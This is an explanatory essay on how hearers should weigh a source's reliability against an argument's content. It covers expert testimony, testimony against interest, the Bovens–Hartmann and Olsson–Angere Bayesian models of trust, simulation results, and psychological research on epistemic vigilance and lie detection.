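Hearers can't always evaluate every step in an argument. To someone who can't follow the physics, David's explanation is impressive noises. Even a competent hearer may have to take a step on trust, because judging its strength can depend on intuitions that come only with decades of experience. For this reason, Yudkowsky would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he also found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books,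 because "algebra trumps authority". The rule works as intended for steps that hearers can check, such as algebra.

In other cases the hearer follows every step, but the premises are testimony. In a dialogue that Hahn and colleagues wrote for an experiment, Dave argues that a drug is safe because fifty experiments found no side effects. In one version he read this in the journal *Science*, and in the other he read it in a circular email from an address at wowee.com. The reasoning is the same in both, but its strength depends on how reliable the report of the fifty experiments is.

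An unreliable source also limits how convincing such an argument can be. Suppose Dave thinks there is a 60% chance that the email's author reports the experiments correctly. Otherwise the author is making things up, and calls the drug safe with probability 0.5 whether or not it is. Even if the experiments would settle the question perfectly, the author would call a safe drug safe with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a dangerous drug safe with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 4, so someone who started out 50% confident that the drug is safe should go no higher than 80%, whether the email describes fifty experiments or five hundred.

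People may disregard the source even when the evidence depends on its honesty. In another experiment by Hahn and colleagues, students read an advertisement for an energy drink that came from either a spam email or a consumer watchdog. When the advertisement cited figures and independent scientific tests, the source made no statistically significant difference to how much the students' beliefs changed. The evidence seemed to screen off the source, even though the students had only the sender's word that anyone had run the tests. But with twenty students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

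A speaker can also mislead by choosing which true premises to mention. Suppose a trial of a useless drug has a 10% chance of looking favourable, and a trial of an effective one has an 80% chance. If a laboratory runs one trial and publishes whatever it finds, a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 8. If a company runs five trials and publishes only one favourable result, it will have one to publish 41% of the time when the drug is useless and almost always when it works, so the ratio falls to about 2.4. The two published reports could be identical, so a reader has to know something about the publisher to judge how strong the evidence is.

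A speaker's omissions can also be evidence. If a reference letter says only that James is punctual and polite, the reader may well think less of his suitability for a university place, because a referee with something better to say would have said it. Hahn and colleagues explain that the size of this effect depends on the source's expertise. The omission counts heavily against James if the writer was in a position to know about his abilities, but little otherwise.

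Finally, an argument that seems good to the hearer may have a flaw the hearer missed. Take the 200 claims in the table that have good arguments, and suppose instead that the arguments only seem good to the hearer. The 40 arguments for false claims each contain a flaw, which an expert would catch half the time. The expert still endorses 144 of the true claims, but only 18 of the false ones. An endorsement then raises the probability that a claim is true from 80% to 89%, and a refusal lowers it to 42%. A hearer who finds an argument convincing should therefore still care a good deal whether an expert agrees.

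This problem is worst for people who overestimate how much they understand. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote in 2024 that popular cranks succeed partly because their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments. Yudkowsky generally advises people to rely more on argument where possible, because they tend to defer too much to authority even when they could partly evaluate the reasons. But he made an exception for global warming, because he thought it involved so many observations that a layperson would do even worse checking them alone than choosing an authority.

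### Choosing between experts

Choosing an authority is hard when authorities disagree. Goldman considers a novice who must decide which of two experts to believe and has no usable opinions on their subject. Much of what the experts say is "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't tell whether it is true. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He lists five kinds of evidence that might give the novice such reasons.

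| Evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The arguments that the two experts give | The argument, if the novice can assess it; otherwise the source |
| Agreement from other experts | The claim, by way of more sources |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | The source |
| The experts' interests and biases | The source |
| The experts' track records | The source |

Only the arguments could make the source irrelevant, and a novice can seldom judge them well enough for that. Goldman suggests using them indirectly, as evidence about the debaters. If one expert answers all of the other's points and the other doesn't answer hers, that is some sign that she knows more, even if the novice can't judge any of the answers. This evidence isn't strong, because a well-coached witness can seem quick and sure without knowing much.

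Judging an expert by agreement or credentials means relying on other experts. Goldman shows that agreement among experts adds no evidence if they only repeat one another. He regards credentials as another kind of agreement, since established members of a field award them to people who have mastered its accepted methods and beliefs. If the whole field shares a bias, both agreement and credentials will reflect it.

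A novice can often find out quite easily whether an expert has an interest in a particular conclusion. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. The gap is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much is due to bias, because companies might also choose to sponsor studies of more promising drugs.

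Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's present claims may still be able to judge earlier ones, because a claim can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anybody there will be able to look up and see. An expert who repeatedly gets such things right must know something that novices don't. The great advantage of this test over credentials is that it doesn't depend on the opinion of anyone else in the field. It works only where the facts eventually become obvious, so it is more useful for judging astronomers than historians of the ancient world.

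A more direct way to settle a question about, say, a drug would be for novices to assess the issue for themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees with Goldman that this is extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage.

### Testimony against interest

A source's interests can also make it more believable. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) discusses speakers who say the opposite of what one would expect from them, such as a conservative policy institute that argues for a carbon tax or a tobacco executive who admits that smoking is harmful. They may lose money, allies or reputation by speaking out, and would be unlikely to risk that without a good reason.

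The likelihood ratio shows why this can matter so much. Suppose a campaigner against some product would call it harmful with probability 0.95 if it is harmful and 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.6, so the campaigner's word is weak evidence. Suppose also that the manufacturer would admit harm with probability 0.1 if the product is harmful and 0.005 if it isn't. The manufacturer's word on the subject is usually useless, but an admission has a ratio of 20, which makes it strong evidence.

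Loi gives several reasons why such a statement may deserve less weight than it seems to:

- Someone may have fabricated it or attributed it to the wrong person.
- The cost may be only apparent, or irrelevant to whether the speaker is reliable.
- The hearer may lack the context needed to judge what the statement cost.
- The speaker may be conceding something for effect. The psychologist Robert Cialdini advises persuaders to acknowledge a weakness before presenting their strengths, because audiences take the concession as a sign of honesty.

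A concession meant to persuade can still have some value as evidence, because it may also harm the person making it. Fabrication reduces that value more than a persuasive motive does. If there is a 2% chance that somebody circulates a fake admission from the manufacturer, whether or not the product is harmful, the likelihood ratio for seeing an admission falls from 20 to about 4.7. Genuine admissions are so rare that even a few fakes make up a large share of those a hearer comes across.

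Loi uses these cases to contrast two approaches to how AI systems should weigh claims. On the "Platonic" approach, a system judges arguments by their logic and evidence and ignores the source by default. On the "Liberal" approach, it may consider the source if it gives its reasons openly and applies the same standards to every side. Loi defends the Liberal approach, arguing that ignoring the source is itself a policy that needs justification. That policy is correct for a mathematical proof, which anyone competent can inspect, but most of what people tell an AI system is testimony that it can't verify.

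When an argument combines reasoning with premises that rest on the author's word, Loi recommends that the system ignore the author when checking the logic and consider the author when judging those premises. The system should also assess the quality of the argument, the credibility of the source and the likelihood that the source really said it as separate questions. Loi found that chat systems conflate them. If an anti-war group seems unlikely to have written an argument for military spending, that is a reason to doubt the byline, but it doesn't make the argument weaker.

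This fits well with Yudkowsky's account. His equation holds for the parts of an argument that a hearer can fully check, and Loi also says to ignore the author for those parts. They differ mostly in emphasis. Yudkowsky worries about people who defer too readily, while Loi worries about a rule that throws away useful information.

Loi's case against the Platonic approach is less convincing on fixed rules. A Platonic system could include a rule that gives extra credit to testimony against interest. Loi objects that how much a speaker loses by breaking ranks varies too much between groups and situations to specify in advance, and so prefers to leave the matter to judgement. But judgement leaves plenty of room for bias. A hearer can easily call an opponent's welcome admission brave and suspect that an ally's unwelcome one is fake. Loi's requirement that expectations about a source rest on its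 record and public commitments, rather than on stereotypes, would help somewhat, and it would help more if hearers had to write down what they expected the source to say before finding out what it said.

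## Bayesian models of how a message changes trust in its source

In his essay "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume gave a rule for hearers in this position. If someone tells him that they saw a dead man come back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that this person is deceiving him or has been deceived, or that the event happened. He always rejects the less probable possibility, which he calls "the greater miracle".

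In modern terms, a report makes a claim more likely true than false only if the hearer had more reason to expect a true report than a false one:

prior × hit rate > (1 − prior) × false positive rate.

Suppose the prior probability of a resurrection is one in a million, and the witness would report one in ten thousand times when none had occurred. Even if the witness would certainly report a real resurrection, the report raises the probability to only about 1%.

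Hume thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", although the reports were true. The prince presumably also thought less of the travellers who brought them. Hume gave a rule for judging the report, but not for how far it should change the hearer's opinion of the witness. Two probability models cover both, one published by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) and the other developed by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere a few years later.

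### The Bovens–Hartmann model

Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either reliable or unreliable, and that the hearer doesn't know which. A reliable source asserts the claim if the claim is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts the claim with some probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true.

They also assume that, before the report, the source's reliability has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. This is usually sensible. As Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out, it would be absurd if vaccines' causing autism affected the reliability of an acquaintance who says that they do. (They mention an exception. If the claim is that people suffer from confirmation bias, its truth would make human sources less reliable.)

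Suppose a hearer gives a claim a prior probability of 0.1, thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the source is reliable, and thinks that an unreliable source would assert the claim half the time. A second hearer agrees about the source but gives the claim a prior of 0.9. The table shows what each would expect on 1,000 occasions like this one.

| Situation | Prior 0.1: occasions | Prior 0.1: assertions | Prior 0.9: occasions | Prior 0.9: assertions |
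|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, source reliable | 70 | 70 | 630 | 630 |
| Claim true, source unreliable | 30 | 15 | 270 | 135 |
| Claim false, source reliable | 630 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Claim false, source unreliable | 270 | 135 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 1,000 | 780 |

The source now asserts the claim, which leaves 220 occasions for the sceptical hearer. The claim is true on 85 of them, so belief in it rises from 0.1 to about 0.39. The source is reliable on 70 of them, so trust falls from 0.7 to about 0.32. For the other hearer, 780 occasions remain. The claim is true on 765 of them, so belief rises from 0.9 to about 0.98, and the source is reliable on 630, so trust rises from 0.7 to about 0.81.

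The same counting gives the general formulas. If *h* is the prior and *r* is the initial trust, then

belief after the report = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a),

trust after the report = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a).

The denominator in both is the probability of hearing the assertion at all.

The two hearers started with the same trust in the source and heard the same message, which had a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, for both. Both became more confident of the claim, but the sceptic now thinks the source is probably answering at random, while the believer trusts it more than before. If the source next makes a claim about an unrelated subject, that claim will therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 9.4 for the believer and only 1.9 for the sceptic. Neither reasoned badly from their starting beliefs, but if the source is reliable, the sceptic's trust in it has moved in the wrong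 direction, as with Hume's prince.

An assertion raises trust in its source if the prior *h* is greater than *a*, and lowers it if *h* is smaller. This helps with an objection to Hume from Richard Price, who arranged the posthumous publication of Thomas Bayes's work on probability. Price pointed out in 1767 that people readily believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result, though the odds against any particular result are enormous. Suppose the prior for a given number is one in a million. A newspaper that printed numbers at random would also have a one in a million chance of printing that number, so *h* equals *a*. A hearer who starts with a trust of 0.7 keeps it at 0.7, and believes the report with a probability of 0.7. A report of a resurrection lowers trust because an unreliable witness is much more likely to report one than a resurrection is to happen. So a hearer should compare the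 probability of the claim with the probability that a source who didn't know the truth would make it.

The model is unrealistic about where reports come from, since few people answer questions at random. Merdes and colleagues defend it as the minimal picture a hearer might form of a stranger. It can also represent a source of intermediate accuracy indirectly. With *a* at 0.5, a trust of 0.7 means that the hearer expects the source to be right 85% of the time. But if a source asserts a claim and later denies it, the hearer must conclude that the source is certainly unreliable and return to their prior belief in the claim, because a reliable source in the model never contradicts itself.

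One advantage of Bovens and Hartmann's model is that it is easy to extend. A doctor may tell a patient that she has a disease, or may pass on a blood test result that is evidence of the disease. In the second case, the model places the test result between the disease and the doctor's report, so the doctor's reliability affects only how accurately she reports the result. Merdes and colleagues think it is less clear how to do this in the Olsson–Angere model.

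### The Olsson–Angere model and anti-reliability

At worst, a source in the Bovens–Hartmann model is useless, but some real sources are anti-reliable, meaning that their reports count as evidence for the opposite of what they say. Collins and colleagues suggest that when a used-car dealer says one car is better than another, a buyer may take that as evidence that it is worse. If the villager who misread the flag nine times in ten never lied about it, he would be right only 10% of the time, and his likelihood ratio would be 1/9. A driver who knew this could learn as much from him as from someone who was right 90% of the time.

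To allow for this, Olsson and Angere let a source have any accuracy *x* from 0 to 1, where *x* is the probability that it asserts a true claim and also the probability that it denies a false one. An accuracy of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 is perfectly anti-reliable. The hearer doesn't know *x*, and so spreads weight over all the possible values. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, calls this spread the trust function. If its mean is *m*, then after the source asserts the claim

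new belief = mh / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)),

new weight on x = old weight × (xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)) / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)).

The first formula is the ordinary odds formula with a likelihood ratio of m/(1 − m). The second shifts weight from accuracies that made the report unlikely to those that made it likely.

Suppose the initial weight rises linearly from zero at *x* = 0 to a maximum at *x* = 1, so that the hearer expects the source to be right two-thirds of the time. If the source asserts a claim with a prior of 0.1, belief in the claim rises to about 0.18, and the source's expected accuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.55. If the prior is 0.9, belief rises to about 0.95, and expected accuracy rises to 0.74. So hearers with different priors come to disagree about the source in this model too.

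The models differ once the expected accuracy falls below one half:

| | Source asserts something the hearer already believes | Source asserts something the hearer disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy above 0.5 | More confident in own view; trust rises | Less confident in own view; trust falls |
| Expected accuracy below 0.5 | Less confident in own view; trust rises | More confident in own view; trust falls |

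In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson 2020), Mary and John hear the same source. Mary thinks a claim is 75% likely and expects the source to be right 54% of the time, while John's figures are 25% and 46%. When the source asserts the claim, by the formula above, Mary's belief rises to 78% and John's falls to 22%.

Mary's and John's beliefs would also have moved apart if both had started out expecting the source to be no better than chance. The source's first assertion would not have changed either's belief in the claim, but it would have led Mary to trust the source slightly and John to distrust it slightly. The second assertion would then have moved their beliefs in opposite directions. This can't happen in the Bovens–Hartmann model, where an assertion never makes a hearer less confident of what it asserts. When many hearers who update as Olsson's model describes talk to one another,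 the same process can divide the group.

Merdes and colleagues find it problematic that a hearer's priors can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. This seems reasonable in the dealer's case, because the dealer's commission gives the buyer an independent reason for distrust. John's case is worse because, if he starts out neutral about the source, his only reason for treating its reports as evidence against the claim is that it disagreed with him before.

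### Whether the prior counts twice

A natural objection is that this is circular. The hearer uses the prior to judge the source, and then uses that judgement to judge the claim, so the prior seems to count twice.

The charge is mistaken for a single message. In the table of 1,000 occasions, the sceptic's new belief and new trust both come from the same 220 assertions, and the hearer doesn't need the lower trust to work out the new belief. The original trust of 0.7 gives a likelihood ratio of 5.7, and multiplying this by the prior odds gives odds that correspond to the same belief of 0.39. This is close to Fricker's advice not to lower one's trust in a speaker before weighing the speaker's word. That procedure gives the right belief about the claim but leaves out what the hearer should then conclude about the speaker.

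If the sceptic first lowered trust to 0.32 and then used 0.32 instead of 0.7 to weigh the same report, the prior would count twice and belief would rise only to 0.18. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake "pre-screening". They argue that it explains why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine so often disagree about which experts are credible. That may be true, but people can also come to disagree about a source without making this mistake. The two hearers in the table reasoned correctly and still did so, only because they started with different priors.

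The lower trust can also be used correctly, as the weight in an average. The claim is certainly true if the source is reliable, and it keeps its prior of 0.1 if the source is unreliable, because the report then has no bearing on the claim. The weighted average is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.1, which is again 0.39. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) describes updating of this form for a person who is told how a piece of evidence came about and isn't sure whether to believe the description.

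Such a person responds to more than likelihood ratios. Suppose one test is positive with probability 0.8 if a claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and another is positive with probability 0.08 and 0.02. The ratio is 4 for both, so someone who fully trusts the descriptions should treat a positive result from either test the same way. Now suppose someone gives each description a 70% chance of being right and, if it is wrong, expects a positive result half the time whether or not the claim is true. The ratio is then about 2.4 for the first test but only 1.3 for the second. A positive result is so unlikely under the second description that it mostly suggests the description is wrong. Noor and Yang's everyday example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable that the reader suspects a scam.

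They prove that anyone who satisfies the other standard conditions for Bayesian updating, whether or not they rely on ratios alone, behaves like a Bayesian who only partly trusts the description. So letting a surprising message reduce trust is compatible with Bayes' rule and doesn't by itself count anything twice.

### What happens with the second message

The charge has more force when the same source speaks again about the same claim, because belief and trust are no longer independent after the first report. Of the sceptic's 220 remaining occasions, the source is reliable on 70, and the claim is true on all 70. If the sceptic remembers only the probabilities that the claim is true (0.39) and that the source is reliable (0.32), and treats them as independent, there seems to be about a 20% chance (0.32 × 0.61) that the source is reliable and the claim is false. In this model, that combination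 is impossible once the source has asserted the claim.

Merdes and colleagues explain that people using the Bovens–Hartmann model have put all of a source's reports into one calculation, which keeps the connection between belief and trust. The Olsson–Angere model stores belief and trust separately after each message and treats them as unconnected when the next one arrives. This makes simulations with many agents much easier to run, but it makes the agents what Merdes and colleagues call "naïve" Bayesians. One can also run the Bovens–Hartmann model this way, as Merdes and colleagues do to compare the two models.

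One cost is that the order of the reports starts to matter. Suppose the sceptic hears the source assert the claim once and deny it once. These are the results in the Bovens–Hartmann model:

| Method and order | Belief | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Connection kept, either order | 0.10 | 0 |
| Stored separately, assertion first | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Stored separately, denial first | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The evidence is the same in every row, so it is hard to see how a difference between the last two could be rational. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, found the same kind of difference in simulations of the Olsson–Angere model. After one report for a claim and one against it, an agent that never changed its trust always returned to its earlier belief, while an agent that updated its trust did not.

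The other drawback is more serious. Suppose the claim is true, and a perfect source asserts it five times to the Olsson–Angere hearer who expects the source to be right two-thirds of the time and gives the claim a prior of 0.1. The table compares this hearer's belief with what it would be if the hearer kept the connection between belief and trust.

| Assertions heard | Belief, stored separately | Belief, connection kept |
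|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

With separate storage, each assertion conflicts with what the hearer believes and so reduces trust. After the second assertion, the expected accuracy is 0.47, so the hearer counts every further assertion as evidence against the claim and ends up less confident of the truth than before the source spoke. Olsson calls this a vicious circle and notes that even a person whose own investigations always give the right answer can become more and more convinced that the claim is false and that their investigations point the wrong way.

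A hearer who keeps track of the connection between belief and trust avoids this. Five assertions in a row suggest either that the claim is true and the source is very good, or that the claim is false and the source is very bad. The hearer began by thinking that good sources are more likely than bad ones, so each further assertion favours the first explanation. The damage in this example therefore comes from forgetting how the belief and the trust arose together, not from letting the message affect both. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes a related danger for people who learn only from selected testimony, whose evidence that a source is good can become the same as their evidence for what it says.

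Assaad and Hahn (2024), in *Rational Polarization*, also criticise the Olsson–Angere model for counting shared evidence twice, which is distinct from the two problems above. Two agents can report beliefs that rest on the same evidence, and a third will treat their reports as separate support.

Keeping the connection also has drawbacks. A real hearer would have to remember either every past report or how each possible accuracy of the source bears on the claim, and seldom knows in advance what else the source will speak about. Merdes and colleagues also object that the hearer's initial trust continues to affect the result however many reports arrive. Suppose a source reports on the same claim thousands of times, asserting it 80% of the time and denying it otherwise. Either the claim is true and the source is right 80% of the time, or the claim is false and the source is right 20% of the time.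 Both explanations fit the reports equally well, so only the hearer's initial beliefs can favour one over the other. The initial weights in the example favour an accuracy of 0.8 over one of 0.2 by four to one, so the reports can multiply the odds of the claim by at most 4. A hearer who initially gave the claim a probability of 0.1 would therefore stop at about 0.31.

Merdes and colleagues conclude from this kind of problem that a hearer who keeps the connection isn't really learning how reliable the source is. That seems right when the source speaks about only one claim, but not in general. The revised trust makes a difference when the source turns to another subject, as it did for the two hearers whose likelihood ratios became 9.4 and 1.9.

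### Outcomes and expectations

In both models, the hearer revises trust in a source according to how well its report fits what the hearer already believes. Hahn and colleagues call this expectation-based updating. They contrast it with outcome-based updating, in which the hearer checks a source's past reports against known facts. Goldman's advice to look at an expert's track record calls for outcome-based updating.

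Outcome-based updating is the special case of expectation-based updating in which the hearer knows whether the claim is true. In the Olsson–Angere formula, the hearer multiplies the weight of each possible accuracy *x* by *xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*), where *h* is the hearer's probability that the claim is true, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The multiplier is *x* if the hearer knows that the claim is true (*h* = 1) and 1 − *x* if the hearer knows that it is false (*h* = 0), which are the correct multipliers for a source that has turned out to be right or wrong. Expectation-based updating uses a guess at the answer instead. As an example of outcome-based updating, a hearer who expects a source to be right two-thirds of the time, and then finds that it was right on eight checked claims and wrong on two, should raise the expected accuracy to about 0.77.

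A hearer can check outcomes for a pregnancy test, but not for a court witness who testifies about a single event. Hahn and colleagues mention that a hearer can judge such a witness indirectly, by looking for speech patterns or eye movements that past cases have linked to lying. But this isn't possible with people the hearer never meets, such as climate scientists.

Von Sydow and colleagues also raise a philosophical difficulty. Outcome-based updating treats the outcome as certain, but nobody observes a pregnancy directly. People see a belly or, later, a baby, and interpret it using their other beliefs. If every observation needs further justification, there is a regress. Von Sydow and colleagues accept that the distinction is still useful in practice, since an untested pregnancy test clearly differs from a birth.

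A hearer who doesn't find out whether a claim was true can either adjust trust in the source by how well the claim fits the hearer's expectations or keep that trust fixed. Adjusting trust helps surprisingly little in simulations, although it seems much more sensible, since a hearer should surely trust someone less after that person says the Earth is flat. Experiments by Collins and colleagues suggest that people do adjust their trust this way.

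Merdes and colleagues simulated single hearers who each received ten reports about one claim from one source. They compared a Bovens–Hartmann hearer, an Olsson–Angere hearer and a "fixed-trust" hearer who assumed throughout that the source was right 66% of the time. The first two updated their trust in the source and stored it separately from their belief in the claim. The researchers varied both the source's true accuracy and the base rate (how often the claim was true) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. They measured error as the squared difference between the hearer's final belief and the truth.

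The three hearers were about equally accurate when they started out undecided about the claim. None coped with an anti-reliable source. A hearer who begins with some trust and no opinion about the claim comes to believe whatever a consistent liar says, and then mistakes the liar's consistency for reliability. The Olsson–Angere model can represent an anti-reliable source, but this hearer could not find out that it was facing one. Starting with neither trust nor distrust doesn't help, because a hearer who thinks the source is no better than chance and has no opinion about the claim learns nothing from any report.

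The comparison is somewhat uneven because the hearers started with different expectations of the source's accuracy. If an unreliable source is right half the time, an initial trust of 0.66 in the Bovens–Hartmann model means an expected accuracy of 0.83, whereas the other two hearers started at about 0.66. The simulation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of how each model represents unreliability, but it still shows that neither way of updating trust gave much advantage over not updating it.

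Fixed trust works so well because a hearer needs only a rough idea of a source's accuracy. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, found conditions under which people can misjudge the quality of their evidence and still form accurate beliefs. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, and eight of its ten independent reports are correct. A hearer who starts at 50% confidence and knows the source's accuracy ends up about 99.98% confident of the truth. One who wrongly assumes an accuracy of 66% still ends up about 98% confident. With enough independent reports, misjudging the strength of the evidence matters little, as long as the hearer is right that the source is better than chance. A hearer who wrongly thinks the source is worse than chance will treat its reports as evidence for the opposite, and expectation-based updating can produce this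 error. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that an isolated hearer with fixed trust will eventually reach the truth if the source is right more than half the time, because the hearer's beliefs don't feed back into their trust.

Merdes and colleagues then gave the hearers some background knowledge by setting each hearer's prior to the true base rate. This should be the best case for judging sources by expectations. This knowledge helped the Olsson–Angere hearer with anti-reliable sources, where it was noticeably more accurate than the other two hearers but still made large errors in many cases. Its estimates of the source's accuracy also became quite good when the base rate was close to 0 or 1.

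But with very reliable sources and extreme base rates, the same hearer did worse than the other two, and even worse than it had done without the background knowledge. It relied so heavily on its expectations that it practically ignored the reports. The earlier example of five assertions shows how this can happen. If only one claim in ten of some kind is true, the right prior for such a claim is 0.1. Yet a hearer who starts there and stores belief and trust separately will come to distrust a perfect source whenever the source correctly reports an exception.

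This limits how useful expectation-based updating can be. A hearer often wants a reliable source for the cases where the usual expectation is wrong, and in those cases this method lowers trust in a source for being right. Keeping belief and trust connected avoids the worst errors, but it can't distinguish a good source asserting a true claim from an anti-reliable source asserting a false one. Checking even a few of the source's other claims can help distinguish them. If the source that kept asserting the unlikely claim has also spoken on ten other questions whose answers are now known, and was right about eight, an accuracy of 0.8 fits that record thousands of times better than an accuracy of 0.2.

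## How people combine source and content

Psychologists have found that people consider both the speaker and the claim, and that their judgement of one affects their judgement of the other. Few people make calculations like those in the Bayesian models while listening to a friend, and psychologists disagree about how well people combine the two judgements.

### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues propose that humans have evolved mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation. They argue that hearers want true and relevant information, while speakers want to have some effect on hearers, which a falsehood will sometimes do better than the truth. If speakers misled hearers too often, hearers would do better to stop listening, and speakers would then gain nothing by talking. Since people still talk and listen, Sperber and colleagues infer that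 hearers can usually tell well enough whom and what to believe.

People can be vigilant without being distrustful. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to walk into them but still watch where everyone is going. They do this mostly without noticing, and take more care when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive.

Some checks concern the source's competence and benevolence, and others concern whether the content fits what the hearer already believes. Nobody could compare each new claim with everything they know, but understanding a sentence brings some relevant beliefs to mind, and the hearer can test the claim against those with little extra effort. Suppose Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy, who thinks Joan is an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara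 replies, "Joan has money." To make sense of this, Andy has to take Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne. He discovers that this conflicts with what he thought about Joan just by working out what Barbara meant.

A hearer can resolve a clash in three ways:

- Reject the message, if the source seems unreliable. This is what most people would do with the drunk's white elephant.
- Correct the old belief, if the source has authority and the belief was weak, as when Gil gives his own age.
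- Lower confidence in either the source or the old belief, if the hearer was confident of both. Suppose the hearer thinks Gil is a doctor, and Lucy says he is only 22. Almost nobody qualifies that young, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor.

When a trusted source contradicts something a hearer believes, the hearer can restore coherence by trusting the source less or by revising the belief. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make whichever change is smaller, and to think about it consciously when neither is clearly smaller. A Bayesian hearer would instead do some of each.

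A speaker who expects resistance can offer a premise the hearer will accept and let the hearer check what follows from it. Suppose Barbara thinks that Steve, a friend of hers and Andy's, has a new girlfriend, but she expects Andy to disagree if she says so. She can instead remark that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can accept that on her word and then work out for himself what it suggests. Sperber and colleagues think reasoning exists largely so that speakers can persuade vigilant hearers and hearers can decide when to be persuaded.

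### What young children can do

Children check what they are told from an early age. In studies that Sperber and colleagues review, 16-month-olds notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and two-year-olds often contradict statements they think are false. When several adults, one after another, gave an obviously wrong answer, most three-year-olds still relied on what they saw themselves.

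Children take longer to understand deception. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, tested children with puppets. Three-year-olds already trusted a kind puppet's word over a mean one's. But when told that a puppet always lied, three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children of four and over concluded that the opposite of what it said was true. The older children treated the puppet as anti-reliable, in the terms of the Bayesian models. In another study, the puppet was mean and didn't want the child to find a sweet. Children began to see through its lies at about four and improved over the next two years.

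Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, objects that in these experiments somebody had told the children which puppet was the liar. The experiments show that children can use information about a speaker, but not that they can discover it themselves. The same applies to studies of competence, in which children either heard that one puppet always gave the right answer or watched it do so. This objection is fair, but children do hear from others who tells lies, and they see some mistakes for themselves, so the ability to use such information has some value.

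### Believing first and doubting later

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued in the early 1990s that people automatically believe whatever they understand, and reject it only afterwards, with some effort. In one experiment, participants tried to learn words of Hopi, a Native American language, from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". A signal after each sentence indicated whether the sentence was true or false, and on some trials the experimenters distracted participants during the signal. As Gilbert had predicted, distraction made participants more likely to remember false sentences as true.

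Philosophers call this view "Spinozan", after Spinoza, and contrast it with a "Cartesian" view, after Descartes, in which people can consider a claim without yet believing or rejecting it. If Gilbert is right, people check the source and content after they believe a claim, and may never do so if they are tired or busy.

Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to be vigilant about Gilbert's sentences. Nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star, and somebody who has to guess might as well guess that an assertion was true. They cite similar experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in which automatic acceptance disappeared when the statements would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father".

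Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. Participants mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. This suggests that people who have missed or forgotten the signal fall back on how believable the statement is. Gilbert's experiment couldn't show this because its sentences were neither plausible nor implausible to people who knew no Hopi.

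*Belief*, a philosophical paper that defends the Spinozan view, points out that people use what they accept under distraction as a premise in later inferences. This is good evidence that participants were not just guessing when the experimenters asked. But it doesn't explain why the error reverses for implausible statements, and that reversal is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to accept.

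### Whether vigilance works

Michaelian accepts that people watch for deception but argues that they detect very little of it. Across many experiments, people distinguish lies from honest statements about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

One reason people have trouble detecting lies is that they look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that tested this, only five found that liars avert their gaze more than honest people do, six found the opposite, and 35 found no relationship. People also tend to assume that others are honest. This makes them more accurate when most statements are honest, but it doesn't help them tell honest statements from lies.

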